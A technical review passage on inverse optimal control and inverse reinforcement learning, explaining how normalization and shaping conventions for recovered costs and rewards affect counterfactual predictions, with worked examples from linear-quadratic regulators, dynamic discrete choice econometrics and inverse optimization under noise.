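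The choice of normalization can change how an observer interprets the weights and what he predicts for new conditions, but it cannot change his predictions in the observed setting.

### The sign of a weight

Take again the vehicle whose driver controls the rate of change of the acceleration. Engineers call it the triple integrator: dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = x₃ and dx₃/dt = u. Suppose an observer sets R = 1, allows no cross weights, and arrives at the cost

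x₁² − x₂² + x₃² + u².

Kalman's return-difference identity gives the best gain K = [k₁, k₂, k₃] for this cost. Matching the powers of the frequency on its two sides leaves three equations:

k₁² = 1

k₂² − 2k₁k₃ = −1

k₃² − 2k₂ = 1

The solution that stabilises the vehicle is about [1, 1.82, 2.15]. Read literally, the weight of −1 means that the driver enjoys speed.

Since x₂² + x₁x₃ is the rate of change of x₁x₂, adding any multiple of it leaves the best control alone. Adding 1.5 times it gives

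x₁² + 0.5x₂² + x₃² + 1.5x₁x₃ + u²,

which has the same gain and is never negative. Now the driver seems to dislike speed mildly, and to dislike accelerating away from home.

If c is the coefficient of x₁x₃, the weight on squared speed in this class is c − 1. The cost is never negative when c lies between 1 and 2, so an observer who requires this can report any speed weight from 0 to 1. The driving determines only the speed weight minus c, which is −1. The weights on squared position and squared acceleration are 1 throughout the class, so their signs are facts about the driver, given that he minds effort. The sign of the speed weight is partly a result of leaving out the cross term.

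### The same costs on a changed plant

For predictions, the double integrator is enough. With R = 1 and weights of 1 on squared position and squared speed, every cross weight q₁₂ from −1 to 1 gave the gain [1, 1.73]. Now put the driver in a boat, on water that flows towards home at a speed equal to half the distance from home. If x₂ is the boat's own speed through the water, the first equation becomes

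dx₁/dt = −0.5x₁ + x₂,

and the second is still dx₂/dt = u. The Riccati equation reduces to three lines:

p₁₂² = 1 − p₁₁

p₂₂² = 1 + 2p₁₂

p₁₁ = p₁₂p₂₂ + 0.5p₁₂ − q₁₂

On the old plant the first line was p₁₂² = 1, so the cross weight affected p₁₁ and nothing else. Here p₁₁ appears in the first line too, and the cross weight reaches the gain K = [p₁₂, p₂₂] through it. Substituting the second and third lines into the first gives one equation for p₁₂:

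p₁₂² + 0.5p₁₂ + p₁₂√(1 + 2p₁₂) = 1 + q₁₂.

For q₁₂ = 0, the solution is p₁₂ = 0.43 and the gain is about [0.43, 1.37]. For q₁₂ = 0.9, it is p₁₂ = 0.69 and the gain is about [0.69, 1.55]. The two observers agreed completely about the vehicle, but one now predicts that the driver's reaction to being away from home will be over 50% stronger than the other predicts.

This happens because 2x₁x₂ is no longer purely a rate of change. On the new plant, the rate of change of x₁² is 2x₁x₂ − x₁², so 2x₁x₂ equals that rate plus x₁². A cross weight of 0.9 therefore acts as an extra weight of 0.9 on squared position. Casti's operation on equivalent costs also depends on the plant in general, because it subtracts AᵀM + MA from Q, and A is the plant's matrix.

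Choosing the wrong objective can do little harm. If the true cross weight is 0 and the boat starts at rest in the water at x₁ = 1, the best control has a cost of 0.81. A controller with the other gain has a cost of 0.84, about 4% more.

### The reference payoff in econometrics

Economists meet this problem in dynamic discrete choice models. The standard example is John Rust's 1987 study of when a manager should replace a bus engine. The state is the bus's mileage, and the actions are to keep the engine or replace it, which resets the mileage. Each month the manager also has reasons that the economist cannot see, which the model treats as a random shock to the payoff of each action. When the shocks follow the extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities follow a softmax rule. The manager is then the noisy agent of the earlier sections, and the payoffs that fit his choices are again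 the logarithm of each choice probability plus any potential shaping.

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out what an economist must assume to recover a single set of payoffs from observed choices. If the economist fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the payoffs of one reference action in every state, now and in the future, then exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions fits the data. For any other choice of these assumptions, some other set of payoffs fits the data equally well. In a static model, the economist can still recover the difference between the payoffs of two actions, but not in a dynamic one. There, the economist can recover only the difference in value between two plans. One is to take some action now and the reference action next, and the other is to take the reference action both times,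 with the best behaviour afterwards in either case.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show the effect of the usual assumptions in a model of a firm that can enter or leave a market. The firm pays 9 to enter and a fixed cost of 5.5 in each period it stays, and it receives a scrap value of 10 when it leaves. Its operating profit depends on whether demand is high, medium or low. Economists can often observe the operating profit but rarely the other three numbers, so they set one of them to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated the model twice, once with the scrap value at zero and once with the fixed cost at zero, then predicted the effect of two subsidies that are identical in the true model.

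| | True model | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of leaving | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Payoff of entering | −9 | 0.5 | −113.5 |
| Payoff of staying, high demand | 8 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Chance of entry at low demand, no subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, with 0.9 off the entry cost | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| The same, with 10% off the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

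Both estimated columns are potential shaping of the first, with a discount factor of 0.95. A firm in the market has a potential of 10 in the second column and −110 in the third. With the potential of 10, the payoff from entering is −9 + 0.95 × 10 = 0.5, the payoff from leaving is 10 − 10 = 0, and the payoff from staying falls by 0.5. Magnac and Thesmar's surviving quantity is the same in all three models. Entering now and leaving in the next period is worth −9 + 9.5 in the first, 0.5 + 0 in the second and −113.5 + 114 in the third, which is 0.5 each time. The payoff of 0.5 in the second column therefore correctly gives the value of a brief visit to the market, and it misleads only if someone reads it as the cost of entry and concludes that entry is free.

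A subsidy of 0.9 is safe because adding the same known amount to equivalent payoffs leaves them equivalent. A 10% cut multiplies one payoff, including any shaping it contains, so its effect differs between equivalent payoffs. It amounts to a small tax in the second column and a subsidy of 11.35 in the third. Gao compares this to temperature, where warming from 1°C to 11°C is a rise of 1,000% in Celsius but 53% in Fahrenheit, because a percentage depends on where the scale's zero is.

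Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that only a few changes to payoffs have predictable effects whatever the transition probabilities are. These are adding sums fixed in advance, multiplying all payoffs by a common factor, and adding the same amount to all of them. Removing an action also has predictable effects if the states and transitions stay the same. The effects of changing the transitions are generally not predictable, but if the economist observes the part of the payoff that depends on demand, predictions about a change in how demand moves are the same under either assumption.

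Rust wanted to predict how often the manager would replace engines if replacement cost more. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that, without Rust's assumptions about how costs depend on mileage, the data do not determine the answer for a percentage rise in replacement cost.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested a convention against outside data. Paul Scott's model of American farmland had set the cost of leaving land out of crops to zero. They estimated that cost by using resale prices to measure the land's value to its owner, and they rejected the hypothesis that it was zero. Both versions of the model predict the same long-run response of land use to crop returns, but they predict responses in opposite directions to a tax on fertilizer. The test itself assumes that land sells for what it is worth to the farmer.

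The convention of setting the reference payoff to zero remains in use. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) explains that data on this payoff are rarely available, and warns that the convention is "not innocuous". According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), the problem is worse when firms compete, because rivals' behaviour works like a transition probability for each firm. A fixed subsidy changes how rivals behave, and so changes the dynamics each firm faces. Its effect is therefore not determined, even though it would be for a single firm.

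### Anchor actions and state-only rewards

Machine learning researchers have their own versions of the reference payoff. In *Deep PQR*, Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020) assume that one "anchor" action has a known reward, typically doing nothing, with a reward of zero. They prove that their method recovers the true reward uniquely if the transitions are known. The proof requires the anchor's assumed reward to be correct in every state.

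In the hall and kitchen, suppose the agent's true reward is 1 for each step it begins in the kitchen, with a discount factor of 0.9, and take staying put as the anchor. The shaped reward that gives zero for staying in either room gives 9 for crossing to the kitchen and −9 for leaving it. This doesn't change the best plan in the observed rooms. Now suppose the door can no longer be opened from the hall side. An agent with the true reward stays in the kitchen, since it could not return after leaving. Under the anchored reward, the best plan is to leave the kitchen and push at the locked door forever, earning 9 per push. Leaving is worth −9 + 0.9 × 90 = 72, and staying is worth 0. The anchor fails here because it assigns zero reward to staying in the kitchen, where the true reward is 1.

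An anchor can also be hard to use, because the observer needs enough examples of the agent taking the anchor action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) replaces the anchor with the average reward over the actions the agent takes in each state, which the observer estimates from a separate record of outcomes. In simulations, this method recovered rewards better than the anchor method when anchor observations were scarce and the outcome data were available.

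Another convention lets the reward depend only on the state. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses it in an algorithm called AIRL, which learns the sum of a reward g(s) and a shaping term γh(s′) − h(s). For a noisy agent in a deterministic environment, if the true reward depends only on the state, g recovers it up to a constant and h learns the agent's value function. Without the split, the algorithm learns the advantages, which contain the same information as the agent's policy. In several experiments, agents trained on them in a changed environment merely imitated the expert.

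The guarantee also needs a condition on the dynamics. For example, a night guard who must change floors on every round spends half his rounds upstairs whatever he does, so a preference for upstairs, however strong, does not affect his choice of rooms. A state-only reward fitted to his rounds can therefore contain any preference between the floors. If he moves to a building where he can stay on one floor, the prediction of his behavior depends on which preference the algorithm happened to return. Letting him stay where he is on some rounds would restore the guarantee. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the requirement as a condition on the rank of the dynamics.

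The state-only convention also excludes agents who care about what they do as well as where they are. Unlike a true normalization, it can therefore be refuted by observed behavior, as it was by the agent that usually stays put in both rooms.

### Canonical forms for comparing rewards

Comparing two rewards entry by entry is misleading when shaping can change every entry. Researchers therefore convert each reward to a canonical form, a standard member of its equivalence class, then remove the scale and measure the distance between the results. One simple form uses the known dynamics to choose a shaping potential that makes the rewards of the available actions average zero in every state.

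For the agent that likes the kitchen, this gives 0.45 for entering the kitchen or staying there, and −0.45 for the other two moves. The anchored reward, with its 9 and −9, has the same canonical form, so the distance between them is zero. An agent that gets −1 for crossing and nothing for staying has a canonical form of 0.5 for staying in either room and −0.5 for crossing, which has zero correlation with the kitchen reward across the four moves. The reward of an agent that dislikes the kitchen has a correlation of −1 with the kitchen reward.

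A distance of zero in this sense applies only to the observed rooms. The anchored reward and the true one are at distance zero, yet they differ at the locked door. The best-known measure, EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), avoids this by treating rewards as functions of the state, the action and the next state, and by averaging over a fixed distribution that does not depend on the dynamics. Two rewards at distance zero then differ only by shaping and scale, so they lead to the same best policies under any dynamics. But EPIC can assign a large distance to rewards that no one could distinguish in the given environment, such as the two rewards for the sticking door.

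The method of removing the scale also affects how close two estimates appear. Suppose two estimates of a traveller's weights on time and comfort are (0.01, 1) and (0.02, 1). Dividing each by its weight on time gives (1, 100) and (1, 50), which look far apart, while dividing each by its length leaves them almost equal. Gao analyses this for models of a choice between two options. Fixing one coefficient at 1 sends the rescaled coefficients towards infinity for agents whose original value of that coefficient is near zero, and can change whether a sequence of estimates appears to converge.

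### When a recovered reward transfers

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, when rewards are unrestricted and the observed behaviour cannot distinguish rewards that differ only in how they spread a given average over an action's outcomes, no method can guarantee that the inferred reward will have the right best policies under different transition probabilities. In the sticking door example, rewards of 10 for getting through and −10 for failing were equivalent to zero. Once someone oils the hinge, each passage is worth 10, so an agent with those rewards will go back and forth through the door, while an agent with a reward of zero will be indifferent.

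The same paper finds that, because of potential shaping, a reward inferred at one discount factor is not guaranteed to transfer to another. In the two rooms, the potential of 5 in the hall left the best policy unchanged at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.5, staying in the kitchen forever is worth 2 under the shaped reward, but leaving for a reward of 5.5 and then staying in the hall at −0.5 a step is worth 5. An observer who used this reward to predict the same agent's behavior at 0.5 would wrongly expect it to move to the hall.

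These are worst-case guarantees, and small changes do less damage. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a sufficient condition for a reward learned from a single expert to transfer to local changes in the transition law. It also gives a condition for transfer to any transition law, which requires demonstrations under at least two sufficiently different laws. The boat example is consistent with the local result. If the current is a tenth as strong, a cross weight of 0.9 acts as an extra weight of only 0.09 on squared position, and the gains are close, at about [0.92, 1.68] and [0.96, 1.71].

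Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure how well a reward transfers to other environments. They assume a noisy agent with a known noise level and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment they compute how sharply the agent's best total reward curves as the weights change. Demonstrations, however many, reveal the weights only in directions where the total curves, because changing the weights in a flat direction leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. Flat directions come from shaping and from states the agent cannot reach.

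A reward transfers well to a new environment if the old demonstrations determined its weights in the directions that matter there. Villin and colleagues bound the loss in the new environment by the remaining uncertainty about the weights multiplied by a number that is large when the new environment is sensitive in directions the old data did not constrain. In the driver's case, the cross weight is a flat direction on the road but not on the water.

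### Which convention suits which use

Conventions about scale and about the zero point can give wrong predictions for different kinds of change. The scalar regulator with a = 1 and K = 2 is consistent with both Q = 8, R = 1 and Q = 40, R = 5. If the state weight rises by 10%, both pairs give a gain of 2.13. If it rises by 1, the first gives 2.16 and the second 2.03. Predicting the effect of a fixed change therefore requires knowing the unit of the objective. Kalouptsidi and colleagues could predict the effect of a subsidy of 0.9 because they observed the firm's operating profits in money.

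The speed weight on the triple integrator shows the opposite failure. Increasing its magnitude by 10% changes it from −1 to −1.1 in the first version of the cost, and the gain on speed falls from 1.82 to 1.78. In the equivalent version, the same 10% increase changes the weight from 0.5 to 0.55, and the gain rises from 1.82 to 1.84.

| Use | Convention about scale (R = 1 with one control, a set noise level) | Convention about the zero point (anchor action, no cross weights, zero scrap value) |
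|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour in the observed setting | Harmless | Harmless |
| Removing an action, with the same states and transitions | Harmless | Harmless |
| Adding a known sum to one payoff | Matters | Harmless |
| Changing one payoff by a percentage | Harmless | Matters |
| Changing the dynamics or the discount factor | Harmless | Matters |
| Comparing how much two people care about something | Matters | Matters |

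The table assumes an agent whose choices reveal how strong its preferences are, as the regulator's and a noisy agent's do. In the hall and kitchen example, an exactly optimal agent's behaviour doesn't show how much it prefers the kitchen, so a known bonus for the hall may or may not change its choice. With several controls, setting R to the identity also fixes the relative importance of their errors, which matters once a change in the plant connects them.

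When the convention matters, an observer can report the whole range of predictions instead of one. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues do this in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* because the data determine a single answer to only a narrow set of questions. For the driver in the boat, cross weights from −1 to 1 give gains from [0, 1] to [0.72, 1.56]. At the lower end, the driver ignores his distance from home and lets the current carry him. If his true cost is the one at the upper end, (x₁ + x₂)² + u², drifting home from x₁ = 1 has a cost of 1, compared with 0.48 for the best control.

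## Behaviour that is only roughly optimal

Most of the methods so far assume that an agent always takes the best action, so a single mistake in the record can erase what the observer has inferred. Real records contain mistakes, made by the agent or by whoever wrote the record. Researchers usually handle them by regularization, which means adding a term to an optimization problem to make its solution unique or stable. Papers use the word whether the term is added to the agent's problem or the observer's, and sometimes the formula is the same too. A term in the agent's problem is an assumption about how the agent chooses, whereas one in the observer's problem helps select or stabilize an estimate without assuming anything about the agent.

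### An agent that randomises

Suppose an agent has a finite list of actions, and action a is worth q(a). An exact optimiser always picks the best one. A noisy agent instead chooses probabilities m(a) to maximise

Σ m(a)q(a) − λ Σ m(a) log m(a).

The second part is λ times the entropy of the choice, which is zero when the agent always does the same thing and largest when it picks every action equally often. The number λ is the temperature. Setting the derivatives equal, because the probabilities must sum to one, gives the softmax rule: m(a) is proportional to exp(q(a)/λ). The maximum is V = λ log Σ exp(q(a)/λ), and substituting it back gives

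λ log m(a) = q(a) − V for every action.

If the agent picks the first of two actions 73% of the time and the second 27%, subtracting one equation from the other gives a gap in worth of λ log(0.73/0.27), which is about 1 when the temperature λ is 1. At the same temperature, a 99% to 1% split would give a gap of about 4.6, and a 60% to 40% split a gap of about 0.4. If the agent always picks the first action, the observer learns only that the gap is not negative.

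In a Markov decision process, the worth of an action includes what follows it, so q(a) becomes r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a)V(s′). The equation then rearranges to

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a)V(s′).

This is the formula of Cao and colleagues quoted earlier, with the agent's own value function V as the shaping function v. To prove that any other v fits as well, they build a reward from the formula with v, let V be the value function it produces, and let g = (V − v)/λ. The definition of V then becomes

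exp g(s) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γ Σ P(s′|s, a)g(s′)),

where the first sum runs over the actions. The right-hand side is an average. At the state where g is smallest, it is at least exp(γ min g), so min g ≥ γ min g, and since γ is below 1, min g cannot be negative. The same argument at the largest value shows that g cannot be positive, so V equals v everywhere.

In the hall and kitchen example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1 earns 1 for each step it begins in the kitchen. It heads for the kitchen 71% of the time from either room, so the log odds of that choice are log(0.71/0.29), or about 0.9. An observer who knows the temperature, and knows that the reward depends only on the room, can divide this by the discount factor to recover the true difference in reward between the rooms, which is 1.

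The estimate depends on how often the agent errs. After 100 decisions split 73 to 27, a 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.55 to 1.44. An agent with a true gap of 4.6 makes no mistakes in 100 decisions about 37% of the time, and the estimated gap is then infinite. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives guarantees for finite records of this kind. It estimates the policy as an intermediate step, uses least squares to select one reward from the set that fits, and bounds the error in that reward.

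All this assumes that mistakes become rarer as they become more costly, which is not true of the systematic errors that people make.

### Why the regulator resembles the noisy agent

The linear-quadratic regulator has no randomness, but its gain still gives the observer an equation. In the scalar case, the controller at state x picks u to minimise Ru² + 2Pxu, where the second term is the effect of u on future cost. Because Ru² is strictly convex, setting the slope to zero gives the minimum, u = −(P/R)x. The observer can therefore calculate P/R directly from the control, just as he can calculate the difference in value between two actions from the ratio of a noisy agent's probabilities of choosing them.

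| | What the agent chooses | Strictly curved term | What the behaviour gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's agent | An action | None | V(s) ≥ Q(s, a) for unused actions |
| Noisy agent | Probabilities of actions | λ times entropy | λ log π(a\|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) |
| Regulator | A control u | uᵀRu | Ru = −BᵀPx |

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, not the regulator's state weight. Without the curved term, the agent's problem is linear in the probabilities, so its solution is at a corner, as in a linear programme. Cao and colleagues note that the noisy agent becomes the exact one as the temperature falls to zero.

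The two curved terms also set the unit of reward or cost in the same way. The noisy agent's behaviour determines only the rewards divided by λ, and the regulator's determines only Q/R. If the regulator also receives an entropy bonus, its controls follow a normal distribution with mean −(P/R)x and variance λ/(2R). In the first section, Q = 8, R = 1 and Q = 40, R = 5 gave the same gain of 2. At λ = 1 their variances are 0.5 and 0.1, so an observer who knew the temperature λ could tell them apart.

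The terms mean different things, though. R stands for something the agent may really use, such as fuel. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the entropy bonus lets the observer model poor actions as random mistakes. When a driver concentrates harder and takes fewer wrong turns, his λ has fallen but his preferences haven't changed.

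### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Entropy first appeared in inverse reinforcement learning as a rule for the observer to follow when many distributions over behaviour fit the data. Abbeel and Ng had asked for a policy whose discounted feature totals match the expert's, and many policies do. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the matching distribution with the highest entropy, which adds no pattern beyond the matched totals. A result from game theory supports this rule. If an adversary can pick the true distribution from those that match, the maximum-entropy choice minimises the expected log loss.

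Gleave and Toyer derive the method by attaching a multiplier to each matching condition. The multipliers are the weights of a reward, and the policy with the highest entropy is the softmax policy for that reward. Breaking ties by choosing the highest-entropy policy is therefore equivalent to assuming that the agent maximises reward plus entropy. The algorithm computes the softmax policy for the current weights, compares its feature totals with the expert's, adjusts each weight to narrow the difference, and repeats. Choosing the weights that make the expert's record most probable under a softmax policy gives the same answer.

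Suppose a driver can reach town by two coast roads or a motorway, and he takes a coast road on 80% of his trips. If the only feature is whether a road runs by the sea, the maximum-entropy distribution gives each coast road 40% and the motorway 20%, so the inferred weight on the sea is log(0.4/0.2), or 0.69. If the observer's map shows the two coast roads as one option, the same trips give a weight of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, which is twice as large.

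The 2008 version gives each path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, multiplied by the probability of the transitions along it. This works when actions have certain outcomes, but when they don't, the model assumes a taste for risk. Suppose one action pays 1 for certain and another pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. Their weights are e ≈ 2.72 and (1 + e²)/2 ≈ 4.19, so the model predicts that an agent indifferent between the two will gamble 61% of the time. An observer using the model who sees the agent gamble half the time would conclude that it dislikes gambling. Ziebart and colleagues later corrected this with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what it knows when it makes them.

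Cao and colleagues also criticise the path formula because they read it as making each choice depend only on the immediate reward. They conclude that many methods tacitly assume a short-sighted agent. The criticism doesn't apply to the causal version, where the probability of an action also depends on the rewards the agent expects afterwards.

Gleave and Toyer call maximum causal entropy the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning. One reason is that it gives every record of behaviour some probability, even one that no interesting reward makes exactly optimal. Another is that its extensions have scaled to learning rewards from pixels in grid worlds and rewards for simulated robots.

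### Three ways to measure a misfit

Operations researchers mostly left the agent's problem alone and put the allowance for error into the observer's. When no objective makes every recorded decision optimal, the observer looks for the one that misses by least, and so must say what a miss is. Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, compare the usual measures:

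- Residual losses measure how far a decision is from satisfying the conditions for an optimum. Keshavarz and colleagues used one of these, and Bertsimas and colleagues used a relative of it.
- The suboptimality loss is the cost of the recorded decision minus the lowest possible cost, both under the candidate objective.
- The prediction error is the squared distance from the recorded decision to the nearest decision that is optimal for the candidate.

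An investor expects a profit of 2 on each unit of a share and assigns a penalty of θx² to the risk of holding x units. She minimises θx² − 2x, so she holds 1/θ units. Her true θ is 1, so she holds one unit, but a faulty record lists her holding as 0 on half the days and 2 on the other half. The three losses each give a different estimate of θ.

| Loss | Average over the record | Estimate of θ | Predicted holding |
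|---|---|---|---|
| Squared residual | ½(−2)² + ½(4θ − 2)² | 0.5 | 2 |
| Suboptimality | 2θ − 2 + 1/θ | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Prediction error | ½(1/θ)² + ½(2 − 1/θ)² | 1 | 1 |

More days would not help, because the averages stay the same. The suboptimality loss here is θ times the squared distance between the recorded holding and the predicted one, so the observer can reduce the loss from a miss of any given size by lowering θ. He therefore underestimates her risk aversion. In the limit, this leads to the zero objective, for which all three losses vanish.

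The appropriate loss depends on the source of the errors. If the record is accurate and the errors are in the investor's own choices, the softmax rule applies. For a softmax agent, −λ log m(a) equals V − q(a), which is the suboptimality loss with the exact optimum replaced by its smoothed version. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning therefore minimises the suboptimality loss plus a correction that grows as the objective becomes flatter. For the investor at a temperature of 2, the correction adds −log θ to the average loss, and the estimate returns to 1.

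Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues distinguish the same two sources of error. An observer who attributes the errors to measurement should filter out the noise and predict the underlying decision, while one who attributes them to the agent should predict decisions as imperfect as those observed. For the second case they propose a loss that ignores any shortfall up to δ, and a way to find the smallest δ that makes the loss zero for every observed decision. For the investor this gives θ = 1 and δ = 1, because her errors are equally large in both directions. The largest errors determine the answer, so a single recording mistake could change it.

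### What a consistent estimate costs

The investor's case illustrates a general result. In *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015) prove that the methods of Keshavarz and colleagues and of Bertsimas and colleagues are statistically inconsistent, meaning that their estimates can converge to the wrong values as the record grows. Both methods minimise a kind of suboptimality, although the noise is in the decisions. Under regularity conditions, minimising prediction error instead gives estimates that converge to the true parameters. If no candidate objective is right, a slightly relaxed version still approaches the best predictions the candidates allow.

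Estimates converge to the true parameters only if different parameters lead to different decisions in some of the recorded situations. Convergence therefore removes the effect of noise but does not resolve the ambiguities described in the earlier sections.

Noise also makes the inverse problem harder to solve. Without noise, the inverse of a convex problem can be solved in polynomial time. Aswani and colleagues prove that the noisy problem is NP-hard even when the agent's own problem is easy, so no efficient method is known for all cases. Their proof uses an agent whose best decision in situation (i, j, k) is the product aᵢbⱼcₖ. Finding the a's, b's and c's that best fit a table of recorded decisions is the same as finding the best approximation of a three-way table by products, which was already known to be NP-hard. Their first algorithm searches over the possible parameters and is practical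 for up to four or five of them.

Part of the difficulty is that a small change in the parameters can make the prediction error jump. Suppose the firm with two routes ships its ten units by route 1. If the candidate costs are 1 for route 1 and 1.01 for route 2, the prediction error is zero. If the costs are 1.01 and 1, the model predicts that all ten units go by route 2, and the squared error is 200. A strictly convex cost, like the regulator's, has a single best decision that moves continuously with the parameters, so standard statistical arguments apply. For other costs, Aswani and colleagues let the agent's decision fall short of the optimum by a small ε, which smooths the jumps, and then shrink ε. The ε regularizes the estimate, though it looks like an assumption that the agent is slightly careless.

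### Guarding against an unlucky record

When the record is short, an estimate can also fit noise. To limit this, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues assume that the true distribution of situations and decisions lies near the recorded one. They measure nearness by the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. The observer chooses the objective with the smallest worst-case loss over all distributions within a given distance of the recorded one. The researchers interpret this as a regularization of ordinary loss minimization.

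At any chosen confidence level, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the average loss for future decisions if the radius is large enough. The radius has to cover the measurement noise and a sampling term, which shrinks with more data, but slowly when situations and decisions have many coordinates. If they have ten in total, halving the sampling term in the basic version of the theorem takes about a thousand times as much data.

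The method uses the suboptimality loss because minimising it is a convex programme when the candidate objectives are linear. Minimising prediction error, which is what the observer usually cares about, is intractable here too. But if every candidate objective is convex with curvature at least γ, the prediction error is at most 2/γ times the suboptimality. In numerical tests, the robust estimates often predicted new decisions better than the methods of Bertsimas and colleagues and of Aswani and colleagues.

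An objective can keep the loss below a set bound and still be wrong. The investor's estimated θ of 0.71 gives an average suboptimality of 0.83 over her record, while her true θ gives 1, so any method that ranks candidates by this loss alone will prefer the estimate to the true value.

### Choosing from the middle of the set

When several objectives fit an exact record, an estimate at the edge of the set of fitting objectives is fragile. For the firm, the costs nearest to the estimate (5, 3) were (4, 4), and a change of one hundredth in either cost can move all ten units. An observer can instead choose an objective in the set that is as far as possible from the edge.

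Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, measure regret, the extra cost of acting on the chosen objective when another is true. Since only the direction of a cost vector matters, the set of cost vectors that fit the observations is a cone. They prove that the worst-case regret depends on the angle between the chosen vector and the true one. The choice that minimises it is the circumcentre, the axis of the narrowest circular cone that contains the set. If the angle between that cone's axis and its edge is α, and α is below 90 degrees, the worst-case regret is sin α when the true cost vector has length 1 and allowed decisions are at most 1 apart.

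The costs that fit the firm's behaviour range from the direction (0, 1) to the direction (1, 1), a wedge of 45 degrees. The middle of the wedge is the direction (1, 2.41), which is at most 22.5 degrees from the true costs, so its worst regret is 0.38. The worst regret for the tied costs (1, 1) is 0.71.

With more than two costs, the circumcentre can lie on the edge of the set. For example, if a flat slice through such a cone is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle containing it has its centre at (5, 0), on the long side. Besbes and colleagues show that total regret can then grow in proportion to time for an observer who re-estimates after every decision. An adversary can repeatedly offer two options that nearly tie under the circumcentre, so that the observer chooses badly and the correct choice rules out almost none of the candidates. Replacing the set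 at each step with a smooth cone that contains it keeps the centre in the interior, and regret then grows only logarithmically with time.

Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, propose the incentre instead, the vector in the cone farthest from its boundary. In the triangle it is at about (5, 0.5). Each face of the cone comes from a recorded decision, so the incentre is the vector that tolerates the largest disturbance of the data. The circumcentre is the safest choice against an adversary who picks the true objective. Besbes and colleagues assume a record without noise, but Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues argue that noise is the more common problem in practice.

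The incentre is also easier to compute than the circumcentre, which is intractable in general. It comes from a convex programme that finds the shortest θ for which the recorded decision beats every alternative by at least the distance between them. The same margin was used earlier to exclude the zero objective. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues show that, with the right measure of distance, this programme is the maximum margin planning of Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, so machine learning researchers had been choosing a central reward since 2006 without describing it that way.

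For the firm, the programme returns the costs (1, 2.41). If the clerk's error, one unit sent by route 2, appears on one day in ten, no cost vector fits every day with a margin, so Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues allow violations but penalise them. As long as the penalty on the size of θ is light, the answer stays at (1, 2.41), because narrowing the gap between the routes' costs would add more to the violation penalty on the nine good days than it would remove on the bad one.

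Recent work in inverse reinforcement learning proposes a third kind of centre, the reward centroid, which is the average of the rewards in a bounded part of the fitting set. A policy's total reward is linear in the reward function, so the policy that is best for the average reward also performs best on average over those rewards. In the hall and kitchen example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, the fitting set is a triangle whose centroid is −1/3 for the hall and 1/3 for the kitchen.

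The agent that walks to the pantry is a better test. Its centroid is −0.29 for the hall, −0.24 for the kitchen and 0.5 for the pantry. With the pantry locked, the centroid correctly predicts that the agent, whose true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, will settle in the kitchen. Ng and Russell's programme made this prediction only for a narrow range of penalties. The kitchen's lead of 0.05 over the hall is based on weak evidence: the agent left the hall by way of the kitchen.

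The average also depends on limiting rewards to between −1 and 1 and giving every reward in that range equal weight, which amounts to a prior belief about the agent. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning makes this prior explicit and produces a distribution over rewards, but Gleave and Toyer say it has worked only in fairly simple environments.

### A consistency result that sets identifiability aside

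Control theorists have recently taken up the statistical question for nonlinear systems with random disturbances. Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, assume that the observer knows how the state responds to each action, including the probabilities of random disturbances. The expert minimises an expected discounted cost, a weighted sum of known features, and always takes the same action in the same state. The observer sees many independent runs, with starting points spread over all the states.

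Their estimator uses the linear programme for a Markov decision process, with one condition for every point in a continuous range. For a candidate cost ℓ and value function V, define

ψ(x, a) = ℓ(x, a) + α E[V(next state)] − V(x),

where α is the discount factor. This is the charge for departing from the best action, which Casti's analysis wrote as D. The observer requires ψ to be non-negative everywhere and minimises its average over the recorded states and actions. To exclude constant costs, for which ψ can be zero everywhere, he also requires its integral over all states and actions to be at least 1. In the two rooms, the same rule would require the charges on the two unused actions to add up to at least 1, so the kitchen's reward would have to exceed the hall's by 0.56.

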